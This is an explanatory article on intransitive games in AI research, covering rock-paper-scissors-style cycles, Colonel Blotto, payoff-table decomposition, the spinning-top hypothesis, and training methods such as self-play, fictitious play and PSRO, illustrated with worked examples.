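# AI in intransitive games: training, measuring and forecasting players when no strategy beats all others

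## What an intransitive game is

An intransitive game is one in which some strategies beat each other in a cycle. The simplest example is rock-paper-scissors, in which paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors, so there is no best choice. Larger games often contain such cycles too, including collectible card games, video games such as StarCraft II and the problem of dividing an army between fronts. These cycles cause problems for AI research because the simplest ways of training a game-playing program and measuring its skill rely on the assumption that any player who beats the current best player is the new best.

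### Three battlefields

Two commanders each divide six units over three battlefields without seeing the other's division. The larger force takes a field, equal forces tie, and whoever takes more fields wins. The division (3,3,0), which puts three units on each of the first two fields and none on the third, beats the even division (2,2,2) by two fields to one. The even division beats (4,1,1), which takes only the first field. But (4,1,1) beats (3,3,0) because it takes the first and third fields.

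This is a small Colonel Blotto game. The mathematician Émile Borel described the first version in 1921. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) traces the colonel's name to a 1950 research memorandum to the US Air Force. Researchers have since used the game to model election campaigns, advertising and the defence of computer networks.

A *strategy* is a complete plan of play, here any of the 28 ways to divide six units over three fields. A *best response* is a strategy that scores highest against a given opponent, so (3,3,0) is a best response to (2,2,2). Each of the 28 divisions loses to at least one other, so a commander will lose if the enemy can guess the division. Paarporn and Marden give this as the practical reason to randomise. A player using a *mixed strategy* picks among strategies at random, with fixed probabilities.

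Some mixtures leave the enemy nothing useful to guess. Hart (2008), in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*, found optimal strategies for every game of this kind in which the two sides have equal forces. Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, sets out Hart's construction, which for six units on three fields means placing 4, 2 and 0 in random order. Dziubiński scores a player by fields won minus fields lost, but the mixture is just as safe when only the majority counts. It averages exactly zero against all 28 possible divisions except the three that put all six units on one field, which it beats a third of the time and otherwise draws with. The order must be random, because a commander who always played (4,2,0) would lose to (0,3,3).

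If both commanders shuffle in this way, neither can gain by changing alone. Such a choice of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*, after John Nash, who proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one. *Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants* (Thananopavarn, 2024) uses a test suited to contests where both sides have the same options: a mixture is an equilibrium if it wins at least as often as it loses against every opponent. This standard is defensive. The shuffling commander never loses on average, but she only draws with an opponent who always plays (2,2,2), even though (3,3,0) would beat that opponent in every game.

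### A table of three agents

Real players rarely beat each other every time, so this example uses win rates. Suppose A, B and C are three versions of a game-playing agent, in a game without draws. A beats B in 80% of games, B beats C in 80%, and C beats A in 60%. A *payoff table* lists, for each pair of agents, the row agent's chance of winning minus its chance of losing. An 80% win rate becomes 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a 60% win rate becomes 0.2.

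| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| **B** | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **C** | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |

To find the equilibrium, let an opponent play A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Then:

- A scores 0.6b − 0.2c
- B scores 0.6c − 0.6a
- C scores 0.2a − 0.6b

If any of these scores were above zero, players would gain by switching to that agent, and if any were below zero, nobody would use that agent. With all three agents in use, all three scores must be zero. The middle line gives a = c, the last gives a = 3b, and the probabilities must add up to one, so the equilibrium mixture is 3/7 A, 1/7 B and 3/7 C. Against this mixture, A scores 0.6 × 1/7 − 0.2 × 3/7 = 0, and B and C also score zero.

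B's share is small because the contest between A and C is close. C gains 0.2 from a game against A and loses 0.6 in a game against B, so one B for every three As is enough to cancel C's gains. *Heterogeneous network promotes species coexistence* (Nagatani, Ichinose and Tainaka, 2018) models three species that displace each other in a cycle and gives a general formula for their shares. Each one's share equals the edge in the contest between the other two, divided by the sum of all three edges. For B that is 0.2 / 1.4, or 1/7.

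*Exploitability* is how much the best possible opponent can win against a fixed agent, beyond the value of the game. The value is what each side earns when both play the equilibrium, which is zero here. In the same table, C can win 0.2 per game from A, A can win 0.6 from B, and B can win 0.6 from C. None of them can win anything from the 3/7, 1/7, 3/7 mixture. These figures cover only three opponents. In *Pick Your Battles*, Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) define an agent's performance as its worst result against all possible agents, and note that in practice a tester can try only a finite set. Measured exploitability is therefore a lower bound, and an untested opponent could raise it.

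### The transitive part and the cyclic part

Few games are purely cyclic. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) that any two-player game in which both sides have the same options, and one side's gain is the other's loss, is the sum of two simpler games. In the *transitive part*, each agent has one strength score, and the difference between two agents' scores gives the result. Elo ratings in chess rest on the same idea. In the *cyclic part*, every agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses against others, so such scores cannot explain any of the results.

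Garnelo and colleagues designed a toy game to combine transitive and intransitive parts. Paper beats rock, but a strong rock also beats a weak rock. An agent can get better at playing rock, or it can switch to paper and do worse against scissors. The three-agent table also combines the two parts, since A has a better record than C across all opponents but loses to C.

Whether *self-play* can be trusted depends on the size of the cyclic part. Self-play trains an agent against its own current version, and each improved version becomes the next opponent. When a single score per player determines who is favored to win, improving against the latest version means improving against every opponent. But a program that starts as A and always trains to the best response becomes C, then B, then A again, so after three steps it is back where it started, even though each version beat the one before. Balduzzi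 and colleagues attribute this failure to self-play's built-in assumption that a version which beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones.

Loops like this are hard to avoid when payoffs have no structure. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, study two players who take turns playing the best response to each other in games with random payoffs. The players end up in a loop unless they reach a pair of single strategies that are best responses to each other, where they stop. For zero-sum games, the formula listed in the paper puts the chance that such a pair exists at 30% when each player has three strategies and about 1 in 9,200 when each has ten. Karelas and colleagues also find that the longest loop grows roughly with the square root of the number of strategies, so in a big game a player might seem to improve for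 a long time before it starts repeating itself. Real games have some strategies that are simply bad, and skill matters in them, so these numbers are better read as describing games with no transitive part than as estimates for any actual game.

### Why the popular strategies keep changing

Players of competitive games call the mixture of strategies in use at a given time the *meta*, short for metagame. *Evolving the Hearthstone Meta* (2019) studies a digital card game using the decks that players can build, their popularity and their win rates against one another. A deck's win rate against the meta is the average of its win rates against the other decks, weighted by how common each opponent is.

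The three-agent table shows why this mixture moves. Suppose 80% of players use A and 10% each use B and C. C then wins 55% of its games, A wins 52% and B only 29%, so players who look at results drift towards C. Once C has 80% of the field, with the rest divided evenly, B wins 71%. Once B has taken over in the same way, A wins 73%. Each time players adopt the agent that beats the current favourite, they make a different agent the best one to switch to. The pace need not be even, because C's initial lead over A is three percentage points and would take many games to notice, while B's advantage in a field full of C is obvious.

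In the model of Nagatani and colleagues, where each species grows by displacing the one it beats, the shares of a well-mixed population circle the equilibrium indefinitely, and their average over one full loop is exactly the equilibrium. The circling dies down if the population lives in three habitats with unequal connections. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014) reports a similar pattern in people: the group's choices cycled, while players' average choices matched the equilibrium of one third each. An average that matches the equilibrium is therefore poor evidence that play has settled. In one session, however, all six players stuck to rock after 72 rounds. The experimenters paid 1 for a draw and only 1.1 for a win, so constant draws earned everybody more than the 0.7 a round expected from random play. When players can gain together like that,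 the game is no longer purely competitive, and the reasoning above no longer applies.

Popularity is also a poor measure of strength. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026) uses tournament data to analyse 14 decks in a trading card game. The most popular deck made up 15.5% of the field, but it had an expected win rate of 46.7% and zero weight in the equilibrium. The deck with the best expected win rate, 52.7%, made up only 5.1% of the field. Players may have had reasons for their choices that a table of single matches leaves out, such as the effort of learning a new deck. Training a program mainly against the most popular deck would still have prepared it for a weak opponent.

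A shifting meta can have three quite different causes, and the payoff table is a good way to keep them apart.

In a cycle among known strategies, the table stays the same and only how often each strategy is used changes, as in the drift from A to C to B. Strategies that were popular before become popular again, without anyone having to invent a new one.

**Discovering a new strategy** adds a row and a column to the table. In the battlefields example, if commanders know only (3,3,0), (2,2,2) and (4,1,1), playing each a third of the time is safe. But (0,3,3), which was always legal, draws with (3,3,0) and beats the other two, so the mixture loses to it two games in three and draws the third. (1,4,1) in turn beats (0,3,3), which opens a new circle. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that, in general, an agent that looks inferior may belong to a circle that nobody has seen in full. Someone who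 has only watched rock play paper, for example, will conclude that rock is useless. The search for new strategies often starts from the current favourite, and *Different Forms of Imbalance in Strongly Playable Discrete Games I* (2025) describes card players who design a deck by first trying to beat the most dominant one.

**A change of rules** alters the entries of the table themselves. If the first battlefield counted double, (4,1,1) would draw with (2,2,2) instead of losing to it, and would still beat (3,3,0), which would break the original circle. Commercial games often change their rules. *Change is Hard* (2026) reports that the developer of League of Legends, a team battle game, schedules balance changes every two weeks and adds new characters fairly regularly. *Beyond the Meta* (2023) notes that much research on such games covers only short periods because a model fitted before a change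 may fail after it.

In practice the causes overlap. *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes* (2024) describes players who keep inventing counters to the current meta while developers keep altering the characters. It would be hard to tell from popularity figures alone which of the two changed the meta in a given month. The difference matters for forecasting because a cycle can be calculated from existing results, but a discovery adds results that nobody has yet, and a rule change can make the old ones useless.

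### Two practical questions

Anyone judging an AI player in such a game first needs to know what "stronger" means. Against an even mix of the other two agents, A averages +0.2, B zero and C −0.2, which suggests the order A, B, C. Exploitability also puts A first, but ties B and C. The equilibrium gives A and C equal weight and B far less. In a direct match, C is the favourite against A. All of these results come from the same nine numbers, so saying that one agent is stronger than another means little without specifying the opponents.

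The other question is how well anyone can predict opponents who adapt. Someone who has a complete payoff table and knows the current favourite strategy can calculate the next favourite, such as C after A. Predicting when the change will happen is harder because it depends on the *adaptation lag*, the time between a change in the opponents' strategy and an effective answer to it. A payoff table doesn't show how long players will take to notice an advantage of three percentage points.

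## Measuring how intransitive a game is

How far to trust a single strength score depends on the size of the game's cyclic part, and for most games nobody can work that out from the rules. Tic-tac-toe alone has about 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that behave differently, by the count of Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. Researchers therefore measure a sample of agents:

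1. Collect agents that differ in both strength and style.
2. Play every pair against each other, the same number of times and with each side going first equally often.
3. Put the results in a payoff table.
4. Separate the transitive part of the table from the cyclic part.
5. Check how much of the cyclic part could be luck.

Playing every pair takes many matches, since fifty agents make 1,225 pairs, but skipping a pair can hide a cycle. Suppose the tester has the three agents from before, where A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. If the tester only plays A against B and B against C, Elo ratings fit the results perfectly. Elo multiplies the odds along the chain, so 4 to 1 odds in each pairing make A a 16 to 1 favourite against C, even though A usually loses to C. If the tester only plays B against C and C against A, Elo makes B a 6 to 1 favourite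 against A, even though B usually loses to A.

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that whenever a game has a cyclic part, the ratings Elo converges to depend on who plays whom. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, proved a similar limit for statistical tests. Their tests look for cycles in the part of the results that the ratings don't explain, and can't find any unless the matches include a closed loop.

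### Splitting the table into ratings and a remainder

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives formulas for splitting payoffs into ratings and a remainder. An agent's rating is its average payoff against all agents, including a zero against itself. For each pair of agents, the remainder is the first agent's payoff against the second, minus the difference between their ratings.

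- rating(i) = (sum of row i) / (number of agents)
- remainder(i, j) = payoff(i, j) − [rating(i) − rating(j)]

In the three-agent table, A's row adds up to 0.4, so A's rating is 0.4 / 3 = 0.133. B's rating is 0 and C's is −0.133.

| Match | Payoff | Rating difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.6 | 0.133 | 0.467 |
| B against C | 0.6 | 0.133 | 0.467 |
| C against A | 0.2 | −0.267 | 0.467 |

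The remainder is the same in every match around the circle, so it is a pure cycle of strength 0.467. Squaring the entries turns this into a share. The squared payoffs add up to 0.76, of which the rating differences account for 0.107 and the remainders for 0.653, so about 86% of the squared total is cyclic. (The squares always add up like this, because the two parts are orthogonal.)

A quicker way to find the remainder is to add the payoffs around the circle (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.4) and divide by three. In a bigger table, the remainder between two agents is the average of the sums found by taking each agent in the table in turn as the third member of the circle.

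Balduzzi and colleagues apply the same split to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, because Elo ratings add up on that scale. This changes the cyclic share of the three-agent table from 86% to 84%. A drawback is that a 100% win rate, which does occur in practice, has infinite log-odds. Their real example includes two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and a rival program called Zen. The first AlphaGo version beat the second in 70% of games, the second beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo ratings fitted to these three and five other programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. On the plain payoff scale, 71% of the squared total for this trio is cyclic.

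A large remainder doesn't prove that a cycle exists, however. Suppose D beats E in 90% of games, E beats F in 90%, and D beats F in only 51%. There is no cycle, since the ranking D, E, F places each player above those it usually beats, but the split still puts 65% of the squared total into the cyclic part. Ratings that fit both 90% results would predict that D beats F far more than 51% of the time, and the split counts this error as cyclic. The cyclic part includes everything that rating differences fail to predict, including the margins.

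*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (Vadori and Savani, 2023) shows that fitted ratings can give the wrong favourite for some pairs, not just the wrong margin, even in a table with no cycles. The paper also tests Elo ratings on samples from several games. They gave the right favourite 93% of the time for tic-tac-toe, 84% for Go on a 4×4 board and 71% for a small Colonel Blotto game, compared with 50% for guessing. The share of correct favourites is a cruder measure than the split, but easier to interpret.

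### Counting cycles

Another approach counts three-way cycles without using margins. It starts with a matrix W that has a 1 wherever the row agent beats the column agent and a 0 everywhere else. Each diagonal entry of the cube, W³, is the number of ways to start at that agent, follow three wins and return, which is the number of three-way cycles through the agent. The sum of the diagonal counts each cycle three times, once for each member, so dividing it by three gives the total. The diagonal is 1, 1, 1 for A, B and C, which gives one cycle, and all zeros for D, E and F, which gives none. Statisticians call these cycles circular triads, and *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) describes them as the simplest obstruction to transitivity.

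Ignoring margins makes a cycle of three 51% results count as much as rock-paper-scissors. Measuring long cycles is also impractical, because high powers of W include routes that pass through the same agent twice, and nobody knows a fast way to find the longest cycle in a large table.

### Peeling off layers

Neither number shows whether the cycles are among strong agents or weak ones. Czarnecki and colleagues introduced *Nash clustering* to show this. They find the equilibrium of the payoff table, remove every agent it uses, and call those agents the first layer. They then repeat this with the remaining agents to get the next layer, until none are left. The number of agents in a layer measures intransitivity at that level of strength.

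Suppose A, B and C are joined by a champion that always beats everyone else and a beginner that always loses. The equilibrium is to play the champion, so the first layer has one member. Without the champion, the equilibrium is again the mixture of A, B and C, so those three form the second layer. The beginner is the third layer.

The split also depends heavily on which agents are sampled. Adding the champion and the beginner to A, B and C lowers the cyclic share from 86% to 17%. The results among A, B and C are unchanged, but the two new agents add seven lopsided matches that ratings explain fairly well. A cyclic share therefore means little unless the tester also describes the agents.

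A table may have several equilibria, and Czarnecki and colleagues always use the unique one that spreads its probabilities most evenly. They proved that each layer as a whole at least breaks even against any later layer when both sides mix their members as well as they can, though single members may still lose to agents in later layers. Spreading the probabilities also puts agents who only draw with each other in the same layer. Two flawless tic-tac-toe players would share the top layer, for example, so a wide layer can result from ties rather than cycles.

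### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki and colleagues used these tools to test a guess about the shape of games that people enjoy. They expect a plot of the strategies, with strength as height and the amount of cycling as width, to look like a spinning top, with few cycles among the weakest and strongest strategies and many in the middle. They reason that people like games that reward practice, which requires a transitive part, and that allow different styles to succeed, which brings in cycles. There should be few cycles at the top because style should matter less as players approach perfect play, and few at the bottom because very few strategies lose to all the others.

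They backed the middle of this picture with a proof. Call a game *n-bit communicative* if each player can send the other n bits of information through its choice of moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. The theorem is that for any table of wins, draws and losses between 2ⁿ strategies, such a game contains strategies that produce exactly that table. The proof constructs them:

1. Give each strategy its own code of n bits.
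2. Each strategy opens with moves that spell out its code.
3. Each strategy reads the opponent's code and looks up in the table who is supposed to win.
4. Both play for that result, which means that the appointed loser throws the game.

The table can be anything, including one enormous circle, so the game must contain a cycle of 2ⁿ strategies.

Tic-tac-toe players can signal 5.58 bits through their moves, enough to produce any table of wins and losses among 47 strategies. In Go, each player can fill its own half of the board, 180 points, in any order before one of them resigns. The choice of order carries more than 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The StarCraft II figure, 36,000 bits, assumes 60 tiny, harmless actions a second for ten minutes. Rock-paper-scissors scores zero because the first move ends the game and leaves no time to signal. It still has a cycle,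 so these figures give only a lower bound on how intransitive a game is.

No sensible player would use strategies that resign on seeing the right code. The theorem proves that long cycles exist, but not that they are concentrated in the middle of the strength range or that a training program would ever encounter them. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge this. They repeated the calculation for tic-tac-toe players that search a fixed number of moves ahead, and found that the guaranteed cycle length drops quickly as the search gets deeper. This is consistent with the spinning top being narrow at its upper end, at least in a very small game.

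### The test on nine games

For the empirical test, Czarnecki and colleagues built agents for eight board games: tic-tac-toe, a reversed version in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, and Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The agents were standard search programs. Looking further ahead made them stronger, and using 50 random seeds at each setting gave them some variety. Some tried to lose. Removing duplicates left about 1,000 agents per game. Every pair played twice, with each agent going first once. For the ninth game, StarCraft II, they used an existing payoff table of 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for that game.

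All nine games produced the spinning-top shape, with the largest layers at middling strength. Several games that the researchers included for comparison did not:

- **Colonel Blotto**, with ten units on five fields, had layers that kept growing towards the top, because stronger play requires more shuffling of the units.
- **The disc game** is an artificial game in which each agent is a point in a circle, and beats every point less than half a turn away in one direction. It is cyclic throughout.
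- **Kuhn poker**, a simplified poker with three cards, looked similar to Blotto.

These exceptions matter whenever the hypothesis is applied outside board games. Blotto is about dividing an army, so cycles may not fade away among good military strategies as they do in Connect Four.

The spinning-top shape in the nine positive results depends a lot on how the researchers chose their agents. They added the deliberate losers to make sure that the lower end of the top would show up. Their many random seeds also produced crowds of agents of about equal strength, and some of the cycles among those agents may come from chance differences that training fixed into their strategies. In the paper's appendix, Czarnecki and colleagues generate random payoff tables by drawing each agent's strength from a bell curve and adding noise to every match. These tables look like spinning tops too, because most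 of the agents are in the middle and near-equals easily form cycles. So a sample with a crowded middle can produce the shape even when the rules of the game don't contribute to it.

Czarnecki and colleagues point out a further weakness in the StarCraft result. All 900 agents came from one training system, in which new agents learned to beat the earlier ones. The earliest agents therefore look as if they were designed to lose, and a fairer sample of weak play might have no narrow lower end. In their view, the table shows the geometry that AlphaStar's training produced, which need not be the geometry of StarCraft II. Vadori and Savani examined twenty AlphaStar agents and found that the top seven formed a straight ranking, the next twelve formed a cycle, and the last lost to all the others. This fits the hypothesis well, but the agents came from the same source.

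### Human chess and xiangqi

Records of human games avoid the problem of artificial agents. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) collected over a billion games from two online chess servers, Lichess and FICS. They sampled 120,000 Lichess games a month, so a table for one year uses about 1.4 million. Human players' strategies aren't labelled, so they sorted players into narrow bands of Elo rating and treated each band as one strategy. Both the layers and the three-way cycles peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700, in every year from 2013 to 2020 and on both servers.

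*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to more than 10,000 games of xiangqi (Chinese chess) from the gaming site PlayOK. The layers were again widest at middling ratings. Cycles were most common among bands that won 40% to 60% of their match-ups.

These studies are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Each rating band averages over many players with different styles, which hides the differences that would cause a cycle. When two bands had no games against each other, both research teams filled the gap with the result predicted by Elo ratings, and those predictions are transitive by construction. Such gaps are probably most common at extreme ratings, where players are scarce, so filling them this way would make the ends of the spinning top look narrow regardless of how people actually play.

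Noise could also make the middle look wider than it is. A higher band usually beats a much lower one, so most cycles have to involve neighbouring bands, whose results are close enough to even that chance could reverse them. By Elo's formula, a ten-point advantage means an expected score of only 51.4%. The xiangqi data are especially sparse. Even with just 30 bands, 10,000 games would average about 23 per pair.

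Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles may explain why many chess players get stuck between 1300 and 1700, since they would need answers to many different styles at once. But most players have ratings in that range anyway, so the overlap is weak evidence that cycles are the cause.

### How many games it takes

Small samples can make a game look intransitive when it isn't. Li and colleagues report a cycle between three versions of a xiangqi program, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63% (the text names the wrong winner for the last of these, but they clearly mean a cycle). Each pair played at least 100 games. If two agents are equally strong and never draw, a given agent will win at least 54 of 100 games about 24% of the time. The true win rate behind the 54% result could easily be below 50%, and then there would be no cycle.

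After 100 games, the standard error of a win rate is about five percentage points, so a true 55% is only one standard error away from 50%. The usual formula for the number of games, with a true win rate of p, is

games ≈ [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

This allows a 5% risk of seeing a difference between equal agents and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| True win rate | Games per pair |
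|---|---|
| 51% | about 19,600 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 80% | about 20 |

Filling in a table of fifty agents at 780 games per pair takes nearly a million games. Testers who play fewer should expect false cycles. If D beats E, E beats F and D beats F, each with a true win rate of 55%, then 100 games per pair will produce a false cycle about one time in ten.

Noise alone can make a game look intransitive when all the agents are equally good. If fifty such agents play 101 games per pair, an odd number so that no match ends level, each match is a coin flip. Three coin flips have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so about a quarter of the 19,600 trios, or 4,900, will look like rock-paper-scissors. The split is also misleading, since on average it puts 96% of the squared total in the cyclic part. The sign that these cycles are noise is that the total is tiny.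 Singh and Davidov show that in a large table, noise increases the average squared remainder by the variance of a single game divided by the number of games per pair. For evenly matched agents and 101 games, that is 1/101, or about 0.01, whereas the average squared remainder for A, B and C is 0.218.

A tester can check this by fitting ratings to the real table, simulating many tables in which those ratings alone determine the win probabilities and each pair plays as many games as it really did, and counting how often the simulated remainder is at least as large as the real one. Singh and Davidov use such simulations to set the thresholds for their tests. For a fixed set of agents, they find that these tests detect cycles much better than the classical test, which counts circular triads. They also find persistent cycles among American professional basketball teams. Any cycle that looks interesting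 is worth checking by replaying its three matches from scratch, because a search through thousands of trios will turn up some cycles by chance.

Finding no cycles is a different matter from showing that there are none. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, turns the usual test around and assumes that a cycle exists until the data rule it out. For each trio, write down the three win rates in order around the circle. A cycle in one direction needs all three to be at least 50%, and a cycle in the other direction needs all three to be at most 50%. For each direction, the test takes every win rate x on the wrong side of 50% and adds up

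2 × games per pair × [x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2 − 2x)]

The tester rejects a cycle at the 5% level when the smallest sum over both directions and all trios exceeds 4.23, however many agents there are. If three agents have a clear order and the stronger agent in each pair wins exactly 55% of games, reaching this threshold takes 423 games per pair. For the earlier D, E and F, it takes about 10,600 because D beats F in only 51% of games.

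## Training against past and varied opponents

On the three-agent table, self-play takes an agent from B to A to C and back to B. The successive versions win 80%, 60% and 80% of their games against the version before, but the agent ends up no stronger than it began.

### The symptoms

A *cross-play table* compares agents from different stages of training or from different training runs. This one shows the percentage of games that each version of the looping agent wins against each earlier version.

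| | v1 (B) | v2 (A) | v3 (C) | v4 (B) | v5 (A) | v6 (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **v2 (A)** | 80 | | | | | |
| **v3 (C)** | 20 | 60 | | | | |
| **v4 (B)** | 50 | 20 | 80 | | | |
| **v5 (A)** | 80 | 50 | 40 | 80 | | |
| **v6 (C)** | 20 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 60 | |
| **v7 (B)** | 50 | 20 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 80 |

The numbers here form diagonal bands. Each version beats the one just before it, loses to the one two steps back and is level with the one three steps back, and then the pattern repeats. Steady progress in a transitive game would put every number above 50, and the numbers would rise towards the left, where the opponents are older. A real agent changes gradually, so each band would cover many saved versions.

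This is easy to miss during training because the win rate against the last version never drops below 60%. Elo ratings make it even harder to notice if each version only plays the one before. An 80% win rate corresponds to a gain of 241 points and a 60% win rate to a gain of 70, so every trip around the loop adds 552 points to the agent's rating, even though the agent is back to being B. Testing against a fixed panel of opponents is more accurate. Against an even mix of A, B and C, the agent wins 50% of its games as B, 57% as A and 43% as C, so its score rises and falls without climbing overall. Testing against a single old version isn't enough, since the agent beats the version four steps back as often as it beats the last one.

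### When self-play is enough

None of this happens when a single strength score decides who is favoured. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play has an advantage in such games over training against a fixed opponent. Once an agent wins nearly every game against a weak opponent, further improvement barely changes the results, so the agent has little left to learn from. Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent is always about as strong as the agent.

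Plain self-play can also work in games that are likely to have some cycles. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used it for a real-time strategy game with hidden information and rewarded the agent only for winning. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It also came first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder. The strongest version for deployment used a running average of the network's parameters, which smooths out recent changes.

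One of those players had 256 games to look for a weakness, so this is good evidence that the agent was hard for humans to beat. A program trained specifically to beat the agent might still succeed.

### Fictitious play

The oldest remedy is *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951. The agent trains against the average of all its past strategies:

1. Save the current version.
2. For each practice game, pick one saved version at random as the opponent.
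3. Train a best response to this mixture, then go back to step 1.

In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of the average of all past play approaches zero. On the three-agent table, a player starts with B, then chooses A for six rounds, C for seven and B for three, and the runs keep getting longer. The best opponent can win 0.059 per game against the player's average after 17 rounds, and can still win 0.022 after 89.

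Only the average strategy converges. The strategy played in round 89 is B, which loses 0.6 per game to A, so deploying the latest version would lose the benefit of averaging. The trainer has to keep all the strategies and pick one at random before each game, or train another network to imitate the mixture.

The slow progress takes a lot of computation. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) note in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that every round requires solving an entire reinforcement learning problem, in which the agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The average also gives the weak first version as much weight as the latest one.

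### Double oracle and PSRO

*Double oracle*, published by McMahan, Gordon and Blum in 2003, replaces the plain average with an equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues combined it with neural networks in 2017 and named the result *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response, usually a reinforcement learning run. The loop is:

1. Play the saved agents against each other and fill in their payoff table.
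2. Find the Nash equilibrium of that table.
3. Train a best response to the equilibrium mixture.
4. Add the new agent and repeat, until the best response can't win anything.

If PSRO starts with only B, the first best response is A. The equilibrium between A and B is to play A every time, so the next best response is C. With all three saved, the equilibrium is the familiar mixture of A, B and C, which no strategy in the table can beat. PSRO solves the game after adding two agents, while fictitious play was still exploitable after 89 rounds.

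Each step still needs a full training run, and every new agent must play all the saved ones. The bigger weakness is that the equilibrium depends only on the agents found so far. Some rules choose the training mixture from the saved agents' payoff table alone. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that for any such rule and any number N, there is a game with N strategies in which PSRO either never finds the equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. Some of these games have an equilibrium with just one strategy, which a rule based on the full game's payoffs could reach in at most three steps. Zhang and colleagues built these games to defeat particular rules, so the result describes the worst case rather than what usually happens.

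Their remedy, Global PSRO, scores a new agent by how much it lowers the whole collection's *population exploitability*, which is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the saved agents can achieve against all opponents, including unsaved ones. With only A and B saved, the equilibrium of their payoff table is pure A, which loses 0.2 per game to C. Because B beats C, a mixture of 6/7 A and 1/7 B loses at most 0.086 per game to any opponent.

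In each round, Global PSRO draws several mixtures of the saved agents, one by the usual rule and the others at random, and trains a response to each. It then estimates the population exploitability that would result from adding each response, and keeps the response that gives the lowest. It also keeps the strongest opponent found during this test. One network plays all the candidate responses, taking the mixture as an input, so each response doesn't need a separate training run.

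Zhang and colleagues compared methods on 13-card Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. Averaged over four runs, the estimated population exploitability after 153.6 million steps of play was 0.046 for Global PSRO, 0.132 for the next-best method and 0.193 for PSRO with the usual equilibrium rule. Global PSRO brought no gain in Kuhn poker, which is so small that the saved agents soon cover most of the game. In other games, choosing among the candidates at random removed much of the benefit, which suggests that the selection step matters and not just the extra variety. All the competitors were other versions of PSRO, so the results don't show how Global PSRO compares with methods that don't use a population.

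### Rewarding diversity

PSRO can also stop before it finds useful strategies. In the disc game, the artificial game that is cyclic throughout, any three strategies that form a rock-paper-scissors cycle can be mixed into one that nothing beats. PSRO can then stop adding strategies, even though stronger versions of rock, paper and scissors would win by larger margins against a predictable opponent.

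Balduzzi and colleagues designed the *rectified Nash response* to keep the collection growing. Each agent in the equilibrium gets a successor, which trains only against the agents that the original beats or ties with. In rock-paper-scissors, rock would practise beating scissors, scissors would practise beating paper, and paper would practise beating rock. Training each one against the opponent it loses to would make all three more alike, since rock, for example, would become more like scissors to beat paper.

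This procedure increases a quantity that Balduzzi and colleagues call *effective diversity*:

effective diversity = sum over all pairs of [share of i × share of j × payoff(i, j)], counting only positive payoffs

The shares come from the equilibrium. For A, B and C, each of the three winning match-ups contributes 0.037, for a total of 0.11. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors scores 0.33, and a collection with one dominant agent scores zero. An agent that plays differently from the others but loses to them adds nothing to the score.

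The researchers tested the method on a Colonel Blotto game with ten units and three fields, and on a smooth variant called differentiable Lotto. The method beat PSRO, fictitious play and self-play across a wide range of training budgets. Self-play did worst, but the researchers had used only its final agent. When they kept all the agents from self-play, it slightly outperformed both PSRO and fictitious play at Blotto. Saving old agents may therefore account for much of what the more elaborate methods achieve, at least in Blotto.

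Rectified training can fail when every agent has some narrow weakness, because it can then keep producing specialists that each beat only one opponent. It also trains several agents per round.

Other methods add a bonus for novelty to the usual reward for winning. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of diversity. An agent has *behavioural diversity* if it reaches different situations from earlier agents or acts differently in them. It has *response diversity* if its row of results in the payoff table is far from every mixture of the existing rows. An agent can have one without the other, because a small change in behaviour may reverse a result while a large change may have no effect on results. Liu and colleagues reward both, with adjustable weights, and report the lowest exploitability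 in two simple games and the largest goal difference in a football simulator among the methods compared.

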